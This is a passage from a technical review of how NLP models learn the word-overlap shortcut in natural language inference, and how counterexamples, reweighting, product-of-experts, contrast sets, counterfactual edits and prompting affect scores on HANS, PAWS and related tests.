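- Sequences with a 2 but without the intended feature. In NLI, these correspond to non-entailments with high word overlap.
- Sequences with the intended feature but without a 2. These correspond to entailments with low word overlap.

They trained 1,191 models, using four intended features of different difficulty. They measured difficulty by estimating how many bits it takes to describe the correct answers with the help of a model that is learning the feature. Detecting the number 1 took about 280 bits, while detecting adjacent duplicates took about 250,000.

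The number of counterexamples a model needed depended heavily on this difficulty. When the intended feature was the number 1, models learned it with only one sequence of the first type for every 10,000 that had both features. When the intended feature was adjacent duplicates, equal numbers of the two kinds of sequence were not enough. The models stopped relying on the 2 but didn't reliably use the duplicates instead, unless the data also contained very many sequences with duplicates and no 2.

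Adding only a few counterexamples could replace one shortcut with another. As the researchers added up to about 2,000 sequences with the intended feature but no 2, the models became more likely to answer 1 whenever the 2 was missing. This improved accuracy on the new counterexamples but lowered it on sequences with neither feature. Accuracy began to rise on all kinds of sequence only above about 2,000 counterexamples, or about 1% of the training data.

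The 405 inversions that changed BERT's behavior are only a tenth of that share. BERT probably needed fewer counterexamples partly because pre-training makes grammatical roles much easier for it to detect than adjacent duplicates were for an untrained network. MNLI also already contains many entailments with low overlap. Jha and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to large pre-trained models, and that they can't tell whether the effect depends on the number of counterexamples or on their share of the data.

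Their distinction between the two types of counterexample does apply directly to HANS. Inversion adds only non-entailments with high overlap, which programs can produce easily. Entailments with low overlap are harder to make, because someone has to express the same content in different words. In the artificial task, adding sequences with a 2 but without the intended feature improved accuracy on sequences of that type, but had no significant average effect on sequences with the feature but no 2. HANS would not show whether an improvement was one-sided in this way, because every pair in it has complete overlap.

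### Giving existing counterexamples more weight

Researchers can give more weight to the counterexamples already in the data instead of adding new ones. They usually first train a deliberately weak model that can use only the shortcut, such as a classifier whose only inputs are measures of word overlap. Examples that this *biased model* confidently gets right probably fit the shortcut, while those it confidently gets wrong are probably counterexamples.

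The simplest version, *reweighting*, multiplies the loss on each example by one minus the probability that the biased model gives the correct label. A more common method, *product of experts*, combines the predictions of the biased model and the main model during training. If *p*(*y*) is the main model's probability for label *y* and *b*(*y*) is the biased model's, the combined probability is

*p̂*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) · *b*(*y*) / Σₖ *p*(*k*) · *b*(*k*),

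where the sum runs over all the labels. Training adjusts the main model to reduce −ln *p̂*(correct label) and leaves the biased model unchanged. The researchers then discard the biased model and test the main model alone.

Suppose there are two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and the sentences in a pair share all their words. The biased model gives entailment a probability of 0.9. The main model is undecided, at 0.5 for each label. The combined probability of entailment is

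(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the main model's score for the correct label has a magnitude of one minus the combined probability of that label.

| Correct label | Combined probability of correct label | Loss | Correction with product of experts | Correction in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
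| Non-entailment | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The counterexample now has nine times as much influence as an example that supports the shortcut. In MNLI, about nine in ten pairs with complete overlap are entailments. Nine corrections of 0.1 toward entailment balance one correction of 0.9 away from it, so favoring entailment just because the words overlap doesn't reduce the main model's loss. To reduce the loss further, the model has to use something that distinguishes the one pair from the other nine. In ordinary training, the same ten pairs would produce a net correction of 4.0 toward entailment.

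The method can't help if the data contains no counterexamples. It also gives more weight to mislabeled pairs, because the biased model can't distinguish an entailment with the wrong label from a counterexample.

Min and colleagues list results for a product-of-experts method by Mahabadi and Henderson. On the lexical overlap cases in HANS, it scored 62% on non-entailments and 94% on entailments, compared with 73% and 77% for training with the 1,215 inversions. Product of experts has a slightly higher average and lost almost no accuracy on the entailments, where overlap correctly predicts the label. It still scored only 19% on the subsequence non-entailments. The two studies trained BERT separately, so small differences between their results mean little.

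### Finding counterexamples automatically

A biased model based on word overlap works only if the researchers already know that overlap is the problem. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* avoids this requirement by giving BERT extra training on the examples that a simple word-counting model forgot or never learned, which raised BERT's scores on both HANS and PAWS-QQP.

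Before the extra training, BERT could already separate entailments from non-entailments in HANS to some extent, but only if the cutoff for answering "entailment" was set far above 0.5. Afterwards, the best cutoff was about 0.5. Part of the gain in HANS accuracy therefore came from correcting BERT's overconfidence in entailment rather than from teaching it new grammar, which fits the Missed Connection Hypothesis.

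The forgotten examples helped only when used after ordinary training. When the researchers fine-tuned a fresh BERT on only the 17,748 examples that BERT itself had forgotten or never learned, it scored 49.6% on MNLI and 37.9% on HANS. A random sample of the same size gave 74.7% and 50.8%. Since 37.9% is well below chance, the model may have learned to use overlap the wrong way round.

The choice of simple model also determined which shortcuts the method corrected. Training on the word-counting model's forgotten examples didn't improve accuracy on ANLI or on the "hard" MNLI items, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. When the researchers instead used a simple model that read only the hypotheses, accuracy on the hard items rose from 76.5% to 78.0%. Researchers can use the method without naming the shortcut, but they have to choose a simple model that relies on it.

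UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) used a large language model to search for shortcuts. It then used product of experts with a biased model that receives only the surface patterns found in that search.

| HANS accuracy (%), three runs | Ordinary fine-tuning | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 52.4 (standard deviation 1.7) | 63.8 (4.1) |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 74.5 (1.4) | 78.0 (1.1) |

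With three runs of each method, BERT's gain of 11.4 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 20 points. Results varied much more on the lexical overlap non-entailments, where the three runs with product of experts scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4%. Accuracy on the entailments stayed above 97%, so the gain didn't come from predicting non-entailment more often for every kind of pair.

A much simpler search for shortcuts produced a large part of the improvement. When Ravuru and Srivastava gave the biased model only single words that correlate with a label, BERT scored 60.5% on HANS, but they ran this version only once.

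Removing the patterns from a sentence pair still changed BERT's predictions, though product of experts reduced the effect by 52% on average, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across runs.

In another experiment, they kept the fine-tuned network fixed and retrained only its output layer, on data in which each pattern was equally common under every label. This should have raised HANS accuracy if the network's final summary of a sentence pair contained the grammatical information in a form the output layer could easily use. It didn't for BERT or RoBERTa, though the same method worked best of all on a separate task, detecting toxic comments. BERT may therefore have the "unused" knowledge in its earlier layers but lose it, or fail to combine it, before the output. This fits Brown and colleagues' finding that BERT models with good and bad HANS scores differ mainly in their last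 few layers.

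## Do small edits to existing examples make better tests and better training data?

Templates and word-swapping programs produce counterexamples to a shortcut that researchers have already identified. Researchers can also change a few words in an ordinary example so that a different label becomes correct. Most of the surface clues remain, so a model that relies on them will tend to repeat its old answer. These edited examples have worked well as tests, but researchers disagree about their value as training data.

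### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues had experts write close variants of existing test items, usually with a different correct label. One original item is a true statement that two similarly colored dogs are face to face in a photograph. Changing "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three" makes it false.

The *decision boundary* separates inputs that should receive one label from inputs that should receive another. Near an item *x*, Gardner and colleagues describe it as the set

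{(*x′*, *y′*) : *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε},

which contains every input *x′* within a small distance ε of *x*, along with its correct label *y′*. A *contrast set* is a sample from this set. No formula measures the distance *d* in practice, so the experts judged for themselves what counted as a small change.

Most of the experts had helped build the original datasets. An edit typically took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits took between 17 and 50 hours. Unlike the writers of ANLI, the experts were not trying to fool a model.

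The *consistency* score is the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, its consistency on sets of four is

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

Errors are not always independent. With the same 80% accuracy, consistency would be 80% if the model got each set either entirely right or entirely wrong, and only 20% if no set contained more than one mistake. A consistency score well below accuracy is therefore not evidence of a shortcut by itself.

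| Dataset and task | Original test (%) | Edited items (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, positive or negative movie reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM, support for a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2, statements about photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| MATRES, order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
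| Quoref, what a phrase refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| UD English, grammatical attachment | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| ROPES, applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Every model did worse on the edited items, but the rows aren't comparable because the datasets use different measures and models. None of the ten datasets tests NLI or paraphrase identification.

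The edited items were slightly harder for people too. Researchers who had not written the edits took the tests for four datasets, and they scored lower on the edited items than on the originals, by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. The models' scores fell by 9.6, 4.6, 15.2 and 15.1 points on the same datasets, so difficulty explains only part of their drop. For DROP, some edits added a reasoning step, but the model scored higher on those (67.5%) than on edits that changed the order of events (47.3%).

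Consistency was most informative for the grammar task. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders," the "with" phrase modifies "talks," but in "They demanded talks with great urgency," it modifies "demanded." If the parser's errors on the two versions had been independent, its consistency would have been about 30% (0.647 × 0.460), but it was 17.3%. The parser evidently often chose the same attachment for both versions, which makes exactly one of them right. For the other four datasets with one edit per item, consistency was within three points of the value expected from independent errors, so it added little to the two accuracy scores.

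A contrast set can show that a model fails on some small edits to a test example, but not that it would succeed on all of them, because nobody can write every possible variant.

### Training on originals and edits

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used similar edits for training. *Counterfactually augmented data* combines original examples with versions that people have edited to fit a different label. The researchers told Mechanical Turk workers to make the new label correct, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessarily.

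One movie review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. A worker made the review positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. For NLI, workers edited each SNLI pair four times, changing the premise once and the hypothesis once to fit each of the two other labels. One premise described a woman washing dishes on a river bank, and the hypothesis, "A woman washes dishes in the river while camping," was neutral. Deleting "while camping" made it an entailment.

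These edits should cancel out spurious correlations. In the original reviews, for example, the word "horror" predicts a negative label. Workers had no reason to remove the word when they rewrote a negative review of a horror film as positive, so it appears about equally often with both labels in the combined data.

| Training data (accuracy, %) | Linear model: original reviews | Linear model: edited reviews | BERT: original reviews | BERT: edited reviews |
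|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edits | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The linear model, which only weighs individual words, did no better than guessing on edited reviews when it had trained on originals. BERT lost only five points, possibly because pre-training had exposed it to more varied text. Its NLI results were worse:

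| BERT's training data (accuracy, %) | Original SNLI pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 6,600 edits | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| Both (8,300 pairs) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Including edited pairs in a training set of 8,300 pairs raised accuracy by 20 points on edited premises and 3.5 points on edited hypotheses, but lowered it by 4.3 points on ordinary pairs. Premise edits are hard for a model that relies on clues in the hypothesis, because the hypothesis stays the same while the label changes. A classifier trained on all of SNLI but given only the hypotheses scored 69.0% on the original pairs and 15.4% on the edited premises, far below chance.

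These gains have the same weakness as those from training on HANS templates, because the training and test edits came from the same process. Text from other sources is a better test. With 3,400 training reviews, BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews when half of its training data was edited and 80.0% when none was. The gains were similar on Yelp reviews (89.4% against 85.3%) and Twitter posts (82.9% against 79.3%).

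### Whether edits are better than new examples

For NLI, adding edited examples improved performance outside the training distribution, but no more than adding the same number of new examples. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the same 8,300 original and edited pairs, or on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and tested it on MNLI. Training on the set with edits gave better results than training on its 1,700 original pairs alone, but no better than training on the ordinary pairs.

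One likely reason is that edits repeat most of the original text. The edited data contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data. If editing an example takes a worker as long as writing a new one, as earlier research suggested, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data. Huang and colleagues still consider them valuable for testing.

On a challenge set that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't change the right answer, models trained with the edits did worse than models trained on only the 1,700 originals.

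In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) explain these results by noting that edits can cancel out useful clues as well as spurious ones. Suppose the premise describes a lady with two children eating pizza, and a worker changes "The two children near the lady are eating something" to "The two children near the lady are drinking something." Every word except the verb now occurs once with each label, so a word-counting model would learn to give no weight to "two." It would then miss the contradiction if the hypothesis had "three children" instead.

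They prove for a linear model that edits can do more harm than good if they change too few of the features that determine the label. They also trained RoBERTa on SNLI examples with one kind of edit at a time and tested it on six kinds. Each training set had 1,400 examples, and the scores are averages over five runs.

| Training data (accuracy, %) | Replaced words | Inserted words | Replaced phrases | Changed quantities | Changed negation | Deleted words |
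|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on inserted words improved accuracy on other insertions by four points but lowered it on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases transferred best, probably because that category covers many different changes. Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He mixed more kinds of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed.

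Training on edited data gave higher accuracy on MNLI than training on ordinary SNLI data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Beyond that, new ordinary examples added variety faster than new edits did. BERT scored about the same on MNLI with edited data (60.2%) as with ordinary data (59.7%), but RoBERTa scored lower with edited data (70.0%) than with ordinary data (73.8%). Joshi and He suggest that a stronger pre-trained model can already learn from the rare useful examples in ordinary data, as Tu and colleagues had found.

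The edits also introduced biases by strengthening the links between negation and contradiction and between high word overlap and entailment. The dishwashing edit shows one way the overlap bias can arise, since deleting an unsupported detail leaves an entailed hypothesis made mostly of words from the premise. Models got less than 10% of the HANS non-entailments right, with or without edits in the training data.

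### The case for edits

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple causal model to argue that edits should help. In this model, the label depends on a genuine feature, *x*₁. A spurious feature, *x*₂, has no effect on the label but is correlated with *x*₁ because they share a cause.

If the model measures *x*₁ exactly, linear regression gives *x*₂ no weight. If the measurement of *x*₁ includes noise with variance *s*, and every other constant and noise variance in the example is 1, their formulas reduce to

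weight on *x*₁ = 3/(3 + 2*s*), weight on *x*₂ = *s*/(3 + 2*s*).

With no noise, the weights on the genuine feature *x*₁ and the spurious feature *x*₂ are 1 and 0. With *s* = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and with *s* = 3 both are one third. The less accurately a model measures the genuine feature, the more it relies on the spurious one. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a neural network's imperfect representation of meaning has a similar effect to noise. Edits change *x*₁ and the label but not *x*₂, which breaks the link between *x*₂ and the label.

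To test this account, they replaced words in the training data with random ones. Replacing the words that people had edited lowered a linear model's accuracy by about 11 points on IMDb reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp reviews. Replacing the other words lowered it by about 10 points on IMDb but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp, as the theory predicts for spurious features.

The NLI results fit less well. In those experiments, the researchers trained BERT on words that people had highlighted as reasons for the label.

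| BERT's accuracy (%) | SNLI sample | MNLI, matched genres | MNLI, mismatched genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged training data | 91.6 | 75.6 | 77.9 |
| Random words in place of highlighted words | 71.9 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Random words in place of all other words | 85.4 | 70.8 | 72.8 |

The highlighted words mattered most, but replacing the others also lowered accuracy on MNLI. Kaushik and colleagues note that they selected pairs with at least ten highlighted words, so replacing those words often changed more of the text than replacing the others did.

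This account is compatible with Joshi and He's objection. The causal model has only one genuine feature, so an edit can't leave any out, whereas Joshi and He consider cases with several features where people edit only some. Such incomplete editing may be why edits helped less for NLI than for sentiment. A reviewer's opinion often appears in many phrases, and most of them have to change to reverse it, but changing one word can be enough to reverse an inference.

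### Edits written by language models

Automatic edits could be cheaper and more varied than human ones, but early methods produced poor training data. Kaushik and colleagues tried four programs that reverse the sentiment of a review. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored at most 78.4% when trained with the programs' output, compared with 80.0% when trained with only the originals and 83.3% when trained with human edits.

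Later methods did better on sentiment. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger and more natural changes, and in some settings its edits gave better results than human ones. *CREST* (2023) found that adding machine edits equal to 4% of the IMDb data improved accuracy on every outside test, but accuracy began to fall when the share reached 85%.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) used GPT-5 mini to rewrite SNLI premises while keeping the hypotheses fixed. A program selected hypotheses with phrases that strongly predict a label, such as "nobody is," and kept only the edits that both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved.

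| Small ELECTRA model (%) | Original SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on originals and edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Trained further on contrast pairs | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Trained further on contrast pairs and fresh SNLI samples | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

Mixing in a new sample of ordinary SNLI pairs on each pass through the data prevented most of the drop on the original test. Román Jaimes interprets the initial gap between accuracy and consistency as a sign that the model was often right for the wrong reasons, but independent errors would produce a similar gap, since 0.816² is about 67%. The same process produced both the training and test edits and never labeled an edited pair neutral, so some of the improvement could come from predicting "neutral" less often.

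In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) let a language model revise its edit until a BERT classifier gave the target label or the attempts ran out. With the best kind of feedback, 68% to 83% of edits to SNLI hypotheses changed the classifier's answer, depending on the language model. With a single simple prompt, 40% to 53% did. On movie reviews, the best rates were above 98%.

The training results varied just as much across tasks. Wang and colleagues compared human edits with edits from OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights. The last row of the table shows the result of the best of six feedback methods for each test.

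| Edits added to training (accuracy, %) | Original reviews | Human-edited reviews | Original SNLI pairs | Human-edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 50.1 | 40.9 | 33.9 |
| Human | 92.7 | 91.3 | 58.4 | 57.0 |
| Machine | 93.1 | 90.9 | 44.1 | 36.9 |

Machine edits matched human edits on reviews but did much worse on SNLI, where most of the feedback methods lowered accuracy on the original test set. The starting model was barely better than guessing on SNLI, so these results may not apply to a well-trained model.

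Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, found a similar gap between tasks using three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models' English edits changed a classifier's answer 87% to 92% of the time for news and other topics, but only 43% to 51% of the time for NLI. Flaws in the edits also limited the gains from training on them. Stronger models available by late 2026 may write better edits.

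These rates are an imperfect measure of quality because they depend on the classifier. BERT trained on all of SNLI correctly labeled only 54% of the premises that people had edited, so it would often fail to recognize good machine edits too. Edits that change the classifier's answer but not the correct one are worse for training than missed edits, because they can enter the data with wrong labels.

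## What happens when models are prompted instead of fine-tuned?

A prompted model receives the task as text and answers by continuing that text, with no change to its weights. In *zero-shot* prompting, the text contains the question and sometimes an instruction. *In-context learning* adds a few solved examples.

BERT and RoBERTa learned the overlap shortcut while training on MNLI and QQP, where overlap helps predict the label. A prompted model doesn't need that training, so it may not follow the shortcut unless its instruction tuning included the same data. But the solved examples in a prompt can also introduce shortcuts, and so can pre-training.

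### How a small training set brings in the shortcut

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, tested the larger RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning. They turned each NLI pair into a fill-in-the-blank problem like those in RoBERTa's pre-training, with the premise, a question mark, a blank and then the hypothesis. They used the probabilities of "yes," "maybe" and "no" in the blank as the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction. This method needs no new output layer, so RoBERTa could answer without fine-tuning.

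They then fine-tuned it on 16 to 512 examples per label. The table shows the median of five runs for the largest size.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with a penalty on weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy (%) | 51.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| HANS accuracy (%) | 62.6 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| QQP F1 score (%) | 35.4 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| PAWS F1 score (%) | 51.8 | 29.6 | 37.1 |

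The F1 score combines precision and recall, so the PAWS figures aren't comparable with the accuracies in earlier sections.

Fine-tuning greatly improved scores on the ordinary test sets but lowered scores on the challenge sets. On the lexical overlap part of HANS, accuracy reached 100% on entailments and fell below 10% on non-entailments.

The small training sample probably explains much of this. RoBERTa was fine-tuned on 1,536 MNLI pairs, 512 for each of three labels. Published counts of non-entailments with complete overlap in all of MNLI range from 241 to 727, so a sample of that size would contain about one to three of them. In other studies, the same model scored 77% to 80% on HANS after training on all of MNLI. Fine-tuning on a small sample can therefore give worse results than no fine-tuning, even when fine-tuning on the full dataset gives better results than both.

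The penalty in the last column discourages fine-tuning from moving the weights far from their pre-trained values:

total loss = α · (loss on the task) + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σ(*θᵢ* − *θᵢ**)²,

where *θᵢ** is the pre-trained value of weight *θᵢ*, and α and λ set the strength of the penalty. It recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS, but only about a third of the loss on PAWS. Bhargava and colleagues had found that adapters, which leave the pre-trained weights unchanged, lowered RoBERTa's HANS score when it trained on all of MNLI. Protecting the weights may help mainly when the training set is too small to teach the exceptions.

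### GPT-3 with sixteen examples

Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, put 16 random MNLI or QQP examples in the prompt of code-davinci-002, a later version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They compared this model with the fine-tuned models of Tu and colleagues.

| Accuracy (%) | Larger BERT, fine-tuned | Larger RoBERTa, fine-tuned | GPT-3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.2 | 89.1 | 77.6 |
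| HANS | 71.4 | 77.1 | 75.3 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 89.0 | 83.5 |
| PAWS-QQP | 40.1 | 39.5 | 73.7 |

Si and colleagues conclude that prompted GPT-3 is more robust because its accuracy drops less between the ordinary test and the challenge set. This argument is weak for HANS, where GPT-3 scored between BERT and RoBERTa and its drop was small because it started from a lower MNLI score. MNLI also has three labels while HANS has two, so the difference between the scores has no clear meaning.

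GPT-3 largely avoided the shortcut in the lexical overlap category, where it got 96.9% of the non-entailments right, compared with 53.7% for subsequences and 42.2% for constituents. On the entailments, it scored between 84% and 88% in all three categories.

The gain on PAWS is much larger, but 73.7% is only slightly above the 71.8% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase." With four examples in the prompt instead of 16, accuracy rose to 80.5% on PAWS and fell to 78.2% on QQP. Part of that change could come from the model answering "not a paraphrase" more often, though that alone can't explain a score of 80.5%. An earlier version of GPT-3, text-davinci-001, scored only 42.4% on PAWS with 16 examples, so prompting alone doesn't remove the shortcut.

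GPT-3 also did well on two of the contrast sets. Its score fell by 0.5 points on the edited IMDb reviews and 9.1 points on the edited Quoref questions. These drops were slightly larger than people's but much smaller than those of the original fine-tuned models.

### Comparing the two methods at the same size

The original GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, about 500 times as many as the larger RoBERTa, so comparing them can't show whether prompting or size makes the difference. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* used seven sizes of OPT, an open model from Meta, with 125 million to 30 billion weights. For each size, the researchers tried both fine-tuning the model on 16 examples and putting 16 examples in the prompt. They repeated this with ten samples and tested the models on the lexical overlap part of HANS.

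| Fine-tuning's lead over prompting on HANS (points) | 6.7 billion weights | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from MNLI | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Examples from RTE, a smaller NLI dataset | 12 | 11 | −2 |

Prompting had no clear advantage at any of these sizes. With MNLI examples in the prompt, only the largest model did well on HANS, and only in four of ten runs. Smaller models mostly scored close to what they would get by always giving the same answer.

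Model size can explain the apparent conflict between these results and those of Utama and colleagues. With more fine-tuning examples, the smallest OPT models improved in ordinary accuracy, but their HANS accuracy stayed low. The larger models improved on both.

The researchers chose the fine-tuned checkpoints in the table by their ordinary accuracy. When they chose by HANS accuracy instead, smaller models looked good too, and 50 random HANS examples were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones. This method requires knowing in advance which shortcut to test for. The paraphrase comparison was uninformative because only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models beat always guessing the most common answer on QQP itself.

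### Writing out an analysis first

In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) tested ten large models on 600 HANS pairs, with eight MNLI examples in the prompt. They also tried *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which each example includes reasoning before the answer and the model writes its own reasoning before answering. Here the reasoning described the structure of the sentences. The table shows eight of the models.

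| HANS accuracy (%) | Entailment | Non-entailment | Entailment, with reasoning | Non-entailment, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56 | 82 | 99 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92 | 81 | 97 | 59 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72 | 91 | 97 | 57 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 97 | 64 | 97 | 58 |
| PaLM | 98 | 60 | 99 | 55 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 39 | 100 | 46 |
| Llama 2 | 94 | 68 | 98 | 51 |
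| CodeLlama | 89 | 69 | 68 | 79 |

Without the reasoning, all eight models did much better on non-entailments than the original BERT, which averaged about 12%, but most still favored entailment. Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM instruction-tuned on many tasks, did worse on non-entailments than PaLM.

The written analysis lowered non-entailment accuracy for eight of the ten models. With it, text-davinci-001 answered "entailment" for nearly every pair. These results come from one hand-written format, and Mueller and colleagues note that tuning the prompts further could improve them. The study did not include reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering, and these may behave quite differently.

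A prompted model's score also depends heavily on the set-up. The HANS scores for code-davinci-002 average 86.5% here, compared with 75.3% in the GPT-3 study, where the prompt had 16 examples. With 600 test pairs, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so the choice of test pairs can't explain the difference.

### Shortcuts from the examples in the prompt

A few solved examples in a prompt often fit more than one rule. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) used this ambiguity to test which rule a model tends to follow. In one of the NLI prompts, the eight examples with one label were entailments with high word overlap, and the eight with the other label were non-entailments without it. The labels were just 1 and 0, and the prompt didn't describe the task. The researchers then tested the model on pairs where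 overlap and entailment pointed to different labels.

The original GPT-3 tended to follow surface features such as overlap, while the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 tended to follow entailment. On average across several features in NLI, question answering and toxic comment detection, GPT-3 followed the intended feature on 39.5% of test items and text-davinci-002 on 59.1%.

| Change to the prompt | Gain for GPT-3 (points) | Gain for text-davinci-002 (points) |
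|---|---|---|
| An instruction to use the intended feature | 1.6 | 12.2 |
| Label words that name the feature | 11.9 | 7.1 |
| An explanation after each example | 14.4 | 6.9 |
| Some examples that fit only the intended feature | 12.9 | 9.4 |

Adding counterexamples to the prompt helped both models, much as adding them to a training set can help a fine-tuned model. However, neither model became reliable on average with any of the changes. Ordinary prompts are usually less ambiguous than these because they name the task or use labels such as "yes" and "no."

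Mueller and colleagues ran a similar test with grammar. Their prompts showed how to turn statements into questions, using examples in which moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always worked. That rule fails for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks," where "haven't" should move rather than "have." Most of the models learned to form questions like those in the prompt, but their accuracy varied widely on sentences where the rule fails. Models whose pre-training included more computer code did better on these sentences, though not on HANS.

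Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) studied a much simpler setting in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained small Transformers to classify bird photographs from labeled examples in the input. The background usually predicted whether the bird was a landbird or a waterbird, and networks trained in the usual way relied on it. Training them on questions where the background no longer predicted the answer reduced this reliance, but the improvement didn't carry over to new tasks with other misleading features. These networks processed images and had no language pre-training, so the result is only an analogy for language models.

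### Answering from memory

Large models can also take a shortcut that relies on facts learned in pretraining, not on MNLI, QQP or the prompt. If the hypothesis matches such a fact, the model may answer "entailment" whatever the premise is.

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested prompted models with short statements about named people, places and things. For example, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas." The researchers replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, as in "George Bush resided in Texas," which doesn't entail the hypothesis. They also showed each model the hypothesis on its own and asked whether it was true, false or unknown.

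On these altered pairs, models answered "entailment" about twice as often when they had accepted the hypothesis as a fact. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM. In a manual check, 9.6% of the altered pairs were entailments by accident, so a few of these answers were correct.

The names appear to trigger the memory. GPT-3.5 recognized 92.3% of the true entailments with the original names, but only 55.3% when they were replaced with other common names of the same kind, a change that doesn't affect the right answer.

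McKenna and colleagues then split the pairs into two groups, those where a model's memory suggested the right label and those where it suggested the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second, while PaLM scored 79.1 and 31.5. The effect depends on the data, since PaLM scored 87.1 on the first group and 83.4 on the second when tested on RTE.

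They found a weaker tendency to answer "entailment" when the verb phrase in the premise was rarer than the one in the hypothesis. Rarer phrases are often more specific, as "sprint" is than "run," so this rule often gives the right answer.

LLaMA and PaLM had no training beyond pre-training, so these habits must have begun there. HANS can't detect the first habit, relying on memorized facts, because sentences such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" don't state facts a model could have memorized. A good HANS score therefore doesn't mean that a model bases its answer on the premise.

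### What newer models score

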